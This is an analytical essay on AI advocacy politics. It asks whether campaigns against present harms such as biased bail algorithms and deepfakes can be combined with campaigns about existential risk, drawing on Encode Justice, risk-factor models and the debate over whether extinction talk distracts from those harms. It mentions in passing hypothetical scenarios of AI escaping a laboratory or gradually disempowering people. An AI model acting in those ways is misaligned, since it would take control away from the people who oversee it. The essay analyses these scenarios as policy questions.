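Some remedies also conflict. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of decentralising AI, which may make rules harder to enforce. A campaigner who mainly fears the power of a few large companies might welcome hundreds of small developers, while one who fears engineered viruses would rather have few enough developers to inspect. A group that campaigns on both concerns has to choose between these approaches, or at least decide which kinds of model each policy should cover.

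### A path from present harms to catastrophe

Present harms from AI could make a catastrophe more likely, even if the two had different causes and needed different laws. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen developed this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the year before the pause letter. Dori-Hacohen is the Connecticut computer scientist whose work the letter cited.

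They took their main concepts from the philosopher Toby Ord. An *existential risk* threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or another permanent disaster, such as a collapse without recovery or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. An existential *risk factor* makes such a disaster more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the governments fighting it would be more likely to develop and use weapons that humanity might not survive.

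Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave no probabilities, but invented ones make the idea clearer. Suppose an extremely dangerous virus has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given decade, and governments would then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to contain it. The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If AI-driven misinformation destroys so much trust that the chance of failure rises to 1 in 5, the chance of disaster doubles to 1 in 500, even though AI had nothing to do with the virus.

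Social media is their most detailed case. Companies use AI to show people whatever keeps them on a site, which is often material that makes them angry. This makes the public more polarised and easier to deceive. Elected representatives become less willing to compromise, so legislatures struggle to pass laws on any serious danger. In a pandemic, fewer people would follow quarantine rules or accept vaccines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to persuasive AI systems. If people no longer knew whom to trust, they would find it harder even to discuss how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

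Another path is rivalry between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI race have a reason to skip safety precautions. The race also takes money and attention from other dangers, and could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons if it turns into a military confrontation. The path from surveillance is shorter, because a repressive regime that used AI to make itself permanent would already be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

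This model supports some parts of a combined campaign much better than others. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of catastrophe that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider, so they tentatively put it first for further research. Surveillance of citizens affects only one, and they rank it lower. The model has no separate path for discrimination. Encode Justice could use the model to defend its work on election deepfakes, but would find little in it about bail algorithms, the group's first issue. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also call their rankings highly uncertain, and they largely set aside AI's benefits, so they don't estimate whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

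They also count diverted attention as a risk factor, citing warnings that governments preoccupied with COVID-19 might neglect climate change and nuclear proliferation. This complicates the claim that AI governance isn't zero-sum. If a pandemic can draw attention away from nuclear policy, one AI campaign can presumably draw attention away from another.

In the risk-factor model, AI mostly makes some other disaster more likely or harder to handle. Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that AI's social harms could add up to a disaster of their own. She contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

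Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments of every type keep their citizens under surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation hamper every attempt to restore order. Governments absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout. Kasirzadeh concludes that a strict separation between social and existential risks is "epistemically unsound".

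The hardest claim to accept is that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have fallen without ruining humanity's future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why the damage would spread fast, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. She accepts that the hypothesis still needs testing, and suggests computer simulations of how the harms would interact. Her list of accumulating harms includes discriminatory profiling, though she says little about what it would contribute to the collapse.

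*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could disempower people without a blackout or war. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI gradually takes over work, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests and the process is effectively irreversible.

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds both scenarios implausible as they stand. He objects that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, such as people organising against it. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it. A youth movement against AI harms is a good example of the feedback Jedlička thinks is missing. If he is right, slow catastrophe is less likely than these scenarios suggest, partly because groups like Encode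 exist.

Even if present harms lead to catastrophe, working on them without mentioning extinction may not be enough, because catastrophe could also come quickly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends roughly that approach, on the grounds that researchers can reduce existential risk by dealing with "tangible and pressing challenges". But a better-informed electorate would do little about a dangerous model that escapes from a laboratory next month.

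Kasirzadeh wants different institutions for the two cases. Regulators in each sector would watch for accumulating damage and share their data, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee advanced AI, as existing authorities do nuclear material. Her argument gives people who fear catastrophe a good reason to care about misinformation, but it gives people who care about discrimination much less reason to campaign on catastrophe.

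### Whether the worries go together

A combined campaign needs an audience that can worry about present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time, and its supporters think most people can. Someone who hears that criminals use cloned voices to rob pensioners learns what AI can do and how little its makers did to prevent such crimes, and both make it easier to believe that AI might help somebody design a virus. Hearing about one danger from a technology seldom makes people feel safer about another, a claim that later survey experiments tested.

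*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of American attitudes, is consistent with this. It covered eight worries about AI, including a robot that recommends cancer treatment, a threat to the respondent's job, and scam calls. People who worried about one tended to worry about the others. The eight items scored 0.87 out of 1 on alpha, a standard measure of how consistently answers go together. But all eight worries concerned particular applications, so the result doesn't show that people who fear scam calls also fear loss of control.

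*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on a wider range of dangers. Each expert chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most worried them for the period from 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. So present harms and catastrophic risks both appear near the top of the list. But the percentages don't show whether individual experts chose both kinds of risk, because they could look much the same if half the experts had picked only present harms and the other half only catastrophes.

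Committed activists may be less flexible than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined how experts' agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" relates to their other beliefs about AI safety. A person who agrees with that statement can be angry about biased policing software but indifferent to warnings of extinction, and arguments about shared causes won't change that.

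### Revanur's change of mind

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that in 2020 she expected society to delegate more and more authority to AI and "gradually hand over the keys", with criminal justice as her main example. She feared that AI "wouldn't be good enough" and that people would overestimate biased or unreliable systems and defer to them anyway. By 2026 she was more afraid that society was "greatly underestimating" what AI could do.

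Friends had tried to argue her out of her scepticism, without much success. She says she changed her mind because ChatGPT came out in her first year of college and she began using language models every day. In 2023 she had partly credited a newspaper article about a manipulative chatbot. In both accounts, the behaviour of AI systems persuaded her more than her friends' arguments had.

An opponent of regulation could say, unkindly, that Encode's founder wants more rules whatever happens to the technology. In that telling, she first warned voters not to trust AI because it didn't work, and now she warns Congress because it works too well.

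She hasn't contradicted herself, since the systems of 2020 differ from those she expects in the future. A single system can also be both capable and untrustworthy. The health-care algorithm could have predicted spending perfectly and still sent help to the wrong patients.

Her story about the keys also still holds after the change. Suppose a court lets software decide who stays in jail before trial. If the software is worse than the court believes, harmless people stay in jail and nobody with the power to release them looks at their cases. If it is better than any judge, the judges lose the habit of checking it and eventually the ability. The court then can't easily take the decision back, even if the software is pursuing something other than what the law requires. In both cases, the court has given up its authority and kept no way to challenge the result.

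*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar process across a whole society. People transfer decisions to systems that *appear* more capable, efficient or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people object and change course. This can happen whether or not the systems are as good as they appear, so it covers both of Revanur's fears. The paper calls the result existential only if people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. A city that depends on scheduling software is far from meeting that condition.

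The two fears conflict when campaigners have to propose a solution. If a bail algorithm is inaccurate, its maker can offer a better one. That partly answers the complaint of 2020 but strengthens the later one, because courts will hand more decisions to a better system. It also changes the case for human oversight, because a judge who overrules a more accurate algorithm is more likely to be making a mistake. Campaigners who want to keep the judge must then defend her on grounds other than accuracy, for instance that a person in jail is entitled to an answer from somebody who can be held responsible.

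The two sides conflict more sharply over whether to believe AI companies. In the stereotypes Bristow and colleagues sketch, the safety side considers the recent excitement about AI justified and the ethics side doesn't. When a company announces that its new model is dangerously capable, a campaigner who started out working on bail algorithms will suspect a sales pitch, while one who fears loss of control will forward the announcement to Congress. An organisation that campaigns on both needs some principle for deciding which claims to trust, or it will seem to believe companies only when they say something alarming.

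Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do when they talk to customers, and to play down the dangers when they talk to regulators. An independent evaluator can test both claims. Probably the best reason for a combined campaign to put audits near the top of its list is that they let it be equally skeptical of both.

But much of the case for acting early concerns models that don't exist yet, which evaluators can't test. Revanur says that to avoid being "blindsided again" she had to accept a "super high and initially uncomfortable degree of extrapolation". An ally who expects progress to stall won't accept that extrapolation, whatever an audit of this year's model finds. Still, by late 2026 some concerns about loss of control rest on incidents that companies have disclosed, which weakens the split between present harms and future risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *The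 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* includes some of these incidents.

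## The objection from AI ethics: extinction talk helps the companies

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk joined calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying that the technology might endanger humanity. Campaigners who fear loss of control could cite these warnings as strong support. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, focused instead on their timing, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She thought it a waste of time to guess whether the executives were sincere, because talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid addressing AI's known harms either way.

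Put this way, the distraction claim is about which dangers get institutional attention through grants, hearings and laws, and whom officials consult about them. The claim can therefore be true even if nobody is lying.

### Who gains from a warning

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described the companies' incentives in Undark in 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He respected many of the signatories and thought most were sincere. But he argued that fixing bias or making up for lost jobs takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less.

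The extinction warning is also good advertising, because it suggests that the product is powerful enough to be worth buying before a competitor does. Critics call this *criti-hype*, a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied the word to extinction warnings from two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned. He didn't doubt their good faith. In his account, the fear justifies the work, because conscientious people who think the technology is this dangerous will want to build it before somebody worse does.

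Extinction warnings also affect who counts as an expert. A committee on superintelligence has no reason to call a man wrongly jailed on the recommendation of bail software, though he knows a good deal about that software. It will call the people who run the few laboratories that might build a superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues list this expert status among the ways critics think the companies benefit, along with appearing to want regulation while escaping rules on "lesser" technologies.

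Gebru made the accusation about regulation more bluntly in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that technology leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this *regulatory capture*, where an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes capture through strict rules instead. Depending on their design, licences, computing-power thresholds and expensive compliance procedures may protect the leading laboratories from smaller developers and open-source competitors. The licence that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 could have had that effect.

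Self-regulation and strict licensing are opposites, though. If a critic takes both a company's opposition to a licence and its support for one as evidence of capture, nothing the company does could count against the claim. Asking who would pay for a particular rule is more useful. A licence that costs every applicant $10 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would put a start-up out of business, while a rule that makes developers liable in proportion to the harm they cause gives OpenAI much less of an advantage.

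### The comparison with tobacco

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings on smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube still argued this way in a 2026 court case about addictive design.

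Kayser-Bril finds it stranger that AI executives announce a danger much larger than any that researchers have documented. Even the nuclear industry, whose reactors can cause real catastrophes, always played down the risk. He argues that in early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of losing civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI systems could control the technology. He thinks Musk had used the same tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

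He also writes that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never mention societal collapse. But in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Most of this evidence is about timing. AI systems also became far more capable between 2021 and 2023, so officials could have added a new danger to their lists without any corporate strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which is not an AI company, published the pause letter of March 2023. None of the executives who signed it stopped work, which makes them look insincere but doesn't show that they wanted to distract anyone. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, and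 thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was powerful and kept telling it. That is plausible, but it means his comparison lacks the kind of internal documents that eventually did so much damage to the cigarette companies.

The detail about Meta and YouTube may be more useful to campaigners than the hyperloop. A technology company applies two standards of evidence, both of which suit it, if it demands conclusive proof that its product harms children but discusses the end of the world without any proof. A youth group can point this out without deciding whether extinction is likely.

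### What a civil-rights group or a union might lose

Calo agrees with people who want to address both concerns that this works in theory, but argues that money and attention are finite. A coalition that gets half an hour with a senator's staff and starts with biological weapons may never reach hiring software. The September 2026 coalition letter, for example, made no separate demand about discrimination.

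A civil-rights group that joins a platform expecting equal billing might also lose its own standard of what is serious. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, made this objection in an interview that Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that if society waits for a threat that would reach even its most privileged member, it implies that threats to minorities don't matter until then. If the group accepts a scale that counts only deaths, a bail algorithm that wrongly jails a thousand people will rank below even a tiny chance of extinction.

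Extinction warnings also cause difficulty for unions, which bargain with the employers who decide whether to automate. A nurses' union, for example, wants its members to believe that a nurse does the job better than the software and that the hospital can choose not to buy the software. Warnings that AI may soon escape all human control make both claims harder to believe.

The labour left is divided on this. Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the dangers are real, and that organised labour and state regulation should confront them together. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* turns the warnings against the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Phillips reported that they had announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research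 until the United States had a strict safety regime. The bill would burden the companies far more than the white papers Calo expected in 2023, or an audit for bias.

These arguments concern extinction talk in general, and no prominent critic from AI ethics, civil liberties or labour appears to have made the distraction claim against Encode or AI 2030 by name. Gebru criticises chief executives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. She says its safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the hostile reply to the pause letter, signed AI 2030. The critics may approve of the youth groups, or they may see little point in criticising students when they could criticise industry figures such as Elon Musk.

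Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that applies most directly to the youth groups, which is that well-meaning people in civil society can accidentally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk. The most likely example in AI 2030 is the concession on "low-risk applications".

OpenAI, however, has clashed with Encode. Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, recounts that Encode filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy arrived at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, has raised $125 million. This is good evidence that parts of the industry dislike what Encode wants from legislators. It is weaker evidence that Encode's warnings don't help the companies, because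 a company can fight a law and still benefit if the warnings make it seem powerful. The warnings may also help one company while annoying another. Khlaaf says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

### Testing the argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of the distraction claim. Most of the seven researchers are philosophers, and Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group isn't neutral. They break the claim into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For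 each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing fear. This is a good answer to the claim that the boom depends on doomsaying, though doomsaying could still have contributed. Lennard's own article reports that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026. That is some evidence against the sales-pitch theory, but a few days of trading don't prove much either way.

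Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives' dominance by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement too. They add that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy companies usually minimised risks, they note, and they conclude that companies can have influence without talking about extinction. Kayser-Bril starts from the same fact but concludes that AI companies have invented a new strategy. Both could be right, since executives who already have influence can still find a new way to use it.

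Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion has held up worst. They cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable", and a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. These are two anecdotes, and in September 2026 three of the industry's best-known leaders were talking publicly about existential risk. Their other argument has held up better. They thought deliberately frightening people would be risky for a company, because frightened people demand more regulation. The Sanders and Casar bill is an example.

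For legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Both examples are less useful now, because California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that rescinding Biden's order was one of President Trump's first acts on returning to office.

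Newsom's veto also shows that present harms can serve as an excuse. He objected that the bill might burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which he said could be just as disruptive. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, likewise said current problems deserved full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculation. If an argument is suspect because it suits a technology company, the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms is suspect too.

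Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise for much the same reason that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute gave in 2023, that the two concerns aren't necessarily zero-sum. They concede that there could be some distraction. Someone worried about bias might spend a research budget on cleaning toxic material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. They call the claims "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false. Critics also don't need all four effects, since they could give up the argument about hype and still be right that grants and hearings have shifted toward extinction risk.

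### What happened to attention in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 analysis of whether attention had moved. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety side. The analysis uses five kinds of evidence: policy, Google searches, social media followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mostly reassuring. Besides Biden's order, members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit was an exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The author gave this less weight because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

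The search data ran from January 2022. The author used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by the same amount. That is a modest change, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 in the model, although the total number rose. The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which the author admits is untrue.

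Critics such as Whittaker and Emily Bender gained followers faster while extinction was in the news. This is ambiguous evidence that extinction coverage drew attention to present harms, because journalists often quoted them on extinction, and someone who followed Whittaker for those comments may have learned nothing about bail algorithms.

Grants are more relevant to the institutional claim. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say when they would spend it.

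So these groups kept their funding, at least in the first months, but foundations often take longer than that to change what they fund. The figures also don't show what share of all AI funding went to present harms. If a foundation doubles its grants for work on discrimination and multiplies its grants for work on extinction by ten, both groups of researchers have more money, but the discrimination researchers are in a weaker position to compete for officials' attention. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) claims that catastrophic talk steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats, which could be true even though DAIR's grants grew.

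The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but rich countries had largely cleaned up their air before they began to worry about the climate. The author came to think that the argument over distraction was drawing attention away from the question of how large the risks are.

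### Why surveys cannot settle it

In later experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept this as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but say it leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

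An institution can give less attention to present harms even if none of its members becomes less worried about them. Suppose a Senate committee holds ten hearings on AI each year, eight of them about discrimination. After a wave of warnings, every senator worries more about extinction and as much as before about discrimination. The committee now devotes six hearings to frontier models and four to discrimination. A survey of the senators would show no loss of concern about discrimination, yet hearings on it have halved. Conversely, voters may forget about biased hiring software while an agency with a legal duty to investigate it continues to do so.

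To settle the institutional claim, researchers would need to track the shares of grants, hearings and staff over several years, and compare places where extinction talk took hold with places where it did not. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 6% of the academic papers in its sample and 4% of the corporate ones covered high-risk areas of deployment, and that none covered addiction to AI systems. Those gaps are serious, but a single count can't show that extinction talk caused them, because researchers could have neglected addiction for many unrelated reasons.

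In early 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect a greater focus on crime and national security, and the institute dropped its focus on bias, a present harm, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. This change did not require a shift in public worry. But extinction talk is unlikely to have caused it, because governments were losing interest in extinction risk too. Fortune reported that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that same week that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

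Economic growth may have displaced concern about both present harms and catastrophic risk. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force counted only four people out of thirty who focused on safety, with the rest there to talk about growth. A civil-rights group left off such an agenda would have little reason to blame the people who warn about extinction, because they were left off too.

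Encode has also changed in a way that a survey of its members might miss. In its early years it described algorithms as "tools of oppression", according to InfluenceWatch. By 2026 Revanur was telling Qureshi that the group wanted to build power "for the cause of AI safety". Qureshi lists two laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as its major victories, and conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers as its allies. The list comes from the introduction to an interview and doesn't cover all of Encode's work, and its members may care about bail algorithms as much as they did in 2020. But someone who joined to fight Proposition 25 could fairly ask how many of its staff still work on bail algorithms.

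## The objection from AI safety: a wide agenda hides the main demand

People who fear extinction have a different worry about groups like Encode, which is that a broad coalition will dilute their goals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi asked Revanur whether a coalition whose members want different things ends up pursuing the lowest common denominator.

People in AI safety make two other complaints that are easy to confuse with this simplest form of the dilution claim. One is that the public stops hearing the warning about extinction once "AI safety" covers everything from fair loans to fake nudes. The other is that a coalition can win good laws that do nothing about the most dangerous systems. A campaign could avoid one of these three problems and still have the other two.

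### What a coalition can agree on

Revanur's allies against preemption include family-first conservatives, mothers who have lost children to AI companions, and singers who don't want their voices cloned. If these allies had to write a joint list of demands and each could veto any item, the list would shrink to whatever nobody minds, perhaps some transparency about how AI companies operate. AI 2030's proposed global authority over computing hardware would probably be vetoed early, because it is expensive and controversial, and protects against a danger that some of the allies may not believe in.

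Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* makes a similar point about striking Hollywood writers, towns that oppose data centres, and researchers who write about the singularity. They all object to something about AI, but they have little cohesion.

PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of frontier models, organised a march in London on 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms. About 300 people came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI UK called the march a great success in building a coalition between AI ethics and AI safety.

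Afterwards the marchers sat at tables to discuss what worried them about AI and what to do about it. One participant, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote that half the people at one table were mostly worried about extinction and half about other things. People at another table said they could all agree only that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The final summary for the whole room mentioned extinction first, but only as one item in a long list.

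PauseAI UK had prepared for this by keeping its own sign-up page and demands, so it could join the march without giving up its call for a pause. Encode Justice and Design It For Us had done much the same in 2024, when each published its own platform. Keeping a separate platform protects a group's demands but doesn't let it control the tone of a shared event, and the same participant complained that most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies.

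The coalition letter and the youth-led agenda of autumn 2026 both kept catastrophic risk, the part that Qureshi's question implies a coalition will drop. Neither made separate demands on discrimination or jobs. The reason may be that family-first conservatives and civil-rights lawyers can agree about deepfakes more easily than about racial bias in the courts. If so, Encode has given up more of its original cause than of its new one to make demands that all its allies can accept.

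### When "AI safety" covers everything

People who feared extinction used to call themselves advocates of AI safety. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), groups with smaller concerns took over the name, so the original users switched to "AI alignment", then lost that name the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to start the movement, coined "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name that nobody could take over, but hardly anyone adopted it.

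Landau-Taylor, a critic of this movement, sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near. He believes the other groups wanted to borrow the authority of the famous scientists who had endorsed the extinction warning. A simpler explanation is that "safety" is an ordinary word. Someone wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition can call the software unsafe without trying to borrow Geoffrey Hinton's authority.

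The confusion could do harm, whatever caused it. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Yudkowsky as wanting separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks to use AI fairly when they make loans. He argued that these are different risks, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Suppose a company reports that it spent twice as much on AI safety this year. If the money went toward stopping its chatbot from insulting people, the report is accurate, but it will falsely reassure a senator worried about loss of control.

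The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid this problem in 2023 by keeping its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. Its introduction explains that people were already discussing a broad range of AI risks but could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. By contrast, AI 2030 asked for drastic controls on computing hardware without mentioning extinction.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* concerns what happens to a policy when politicians don't hear the reason for it. After one AI bill failed, some supporters thought it might have passed if they had watered it down a little more. The essay rejects this, citing Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both men were responding to an ordinary plan to regulate an industry, not to a warning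 about extinction. But they may have understood the warning and preferred to discuss something else, in which case plainer language would have achieved less than the essay suggests.

A long list of demands can also make people doubt that the speaker is serious about the main one. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. Between television appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is.

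The essay is aimed at AI safety figures who comment on housing, the Middle East and other unrelated politics, and it applies less well to a group that campaigns on deepfakes. An astronomer could warn about an asteroid and also about smaller meteorites that were already breaking windows without seeming strange, though she might if she put the asteroid near the end of a list of 22 concerns.

### Laws that miss the dangerous models

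The complaint about the wrong target comes up most often over child safety, because so many legislators want to act on that issue. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* is mostly optimistic, but it concedes that a ban on offering children emotionally manipulative chatbots would do little for adults and even less about wider dangers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, told Transformer he feared a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk in a different way.

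Two members of an AI safety forum disagreed more sharply about the value of child-safety activism. One said children's safety was a bad thing to focus on because most activism in its name does a great deal of harm, and compared any benefit for AI to a stopped clock being right twice a day. The other admitted that some of the activists' demands, such as keeping Google's Gemini away from children under 13, made no sense as a defence against the dangers that worried the forum's members, but said child-safety activists are among the very few people who have got companies to enforce limits on what AI can do. For instance, Google blocks more by default when Gemini generates images than when it writes text, and the member doubted that this would have happened without the activists.

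The point about enforcement is fair, and AI safety campaigners have few comparable successes. But the limit applies only to what a public product shows its users. Google can still run the underlying model without the filter. If a model is dangerous because of what it might do inside the company, keeping its images from teenagers doesn't reduce that danger.

Some child-safety campaigners want laws that reach further. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and media, compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling. He preferred the original version of a California bill to require safety audits of AI products. Legislators weakened the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics distinguishes regulating harms from regulating how companies build their products. A rule about how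 products are built is more likely to cover dangers that nobody foresaw when it passed. The tests would still have to differ between products, as they do for hiring tools and frontier models.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives the fullest account of how a broad campaign could drift towards the wrong laws. He notes that complicated arguments about loss of control haven't produced a mass movement, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general.

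This becomes a problem when the organisers need those people to support a particular policy. AI changes quickly, and so do the useful policies. If a movement had formed a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its main demand would be unworkable now. A mass movement may see dropping such a demand as a betrayal, whereas a small group of experts can drop it within a week.

Campaigners also need to know whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and keep the same goal, but nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be harmful, such as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally. Leicht expects members to turn to causes with clearer results until the movement becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians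 could then satisfy it with almost any AI regulation.

The strongest part of this argument is that broad movements lack a measure of success, but the problem isn't unique to them. A group that campaigns only on extinction can't tell whether the risk has fallen either, and may end up judging its progress by the number of signatures it collects.

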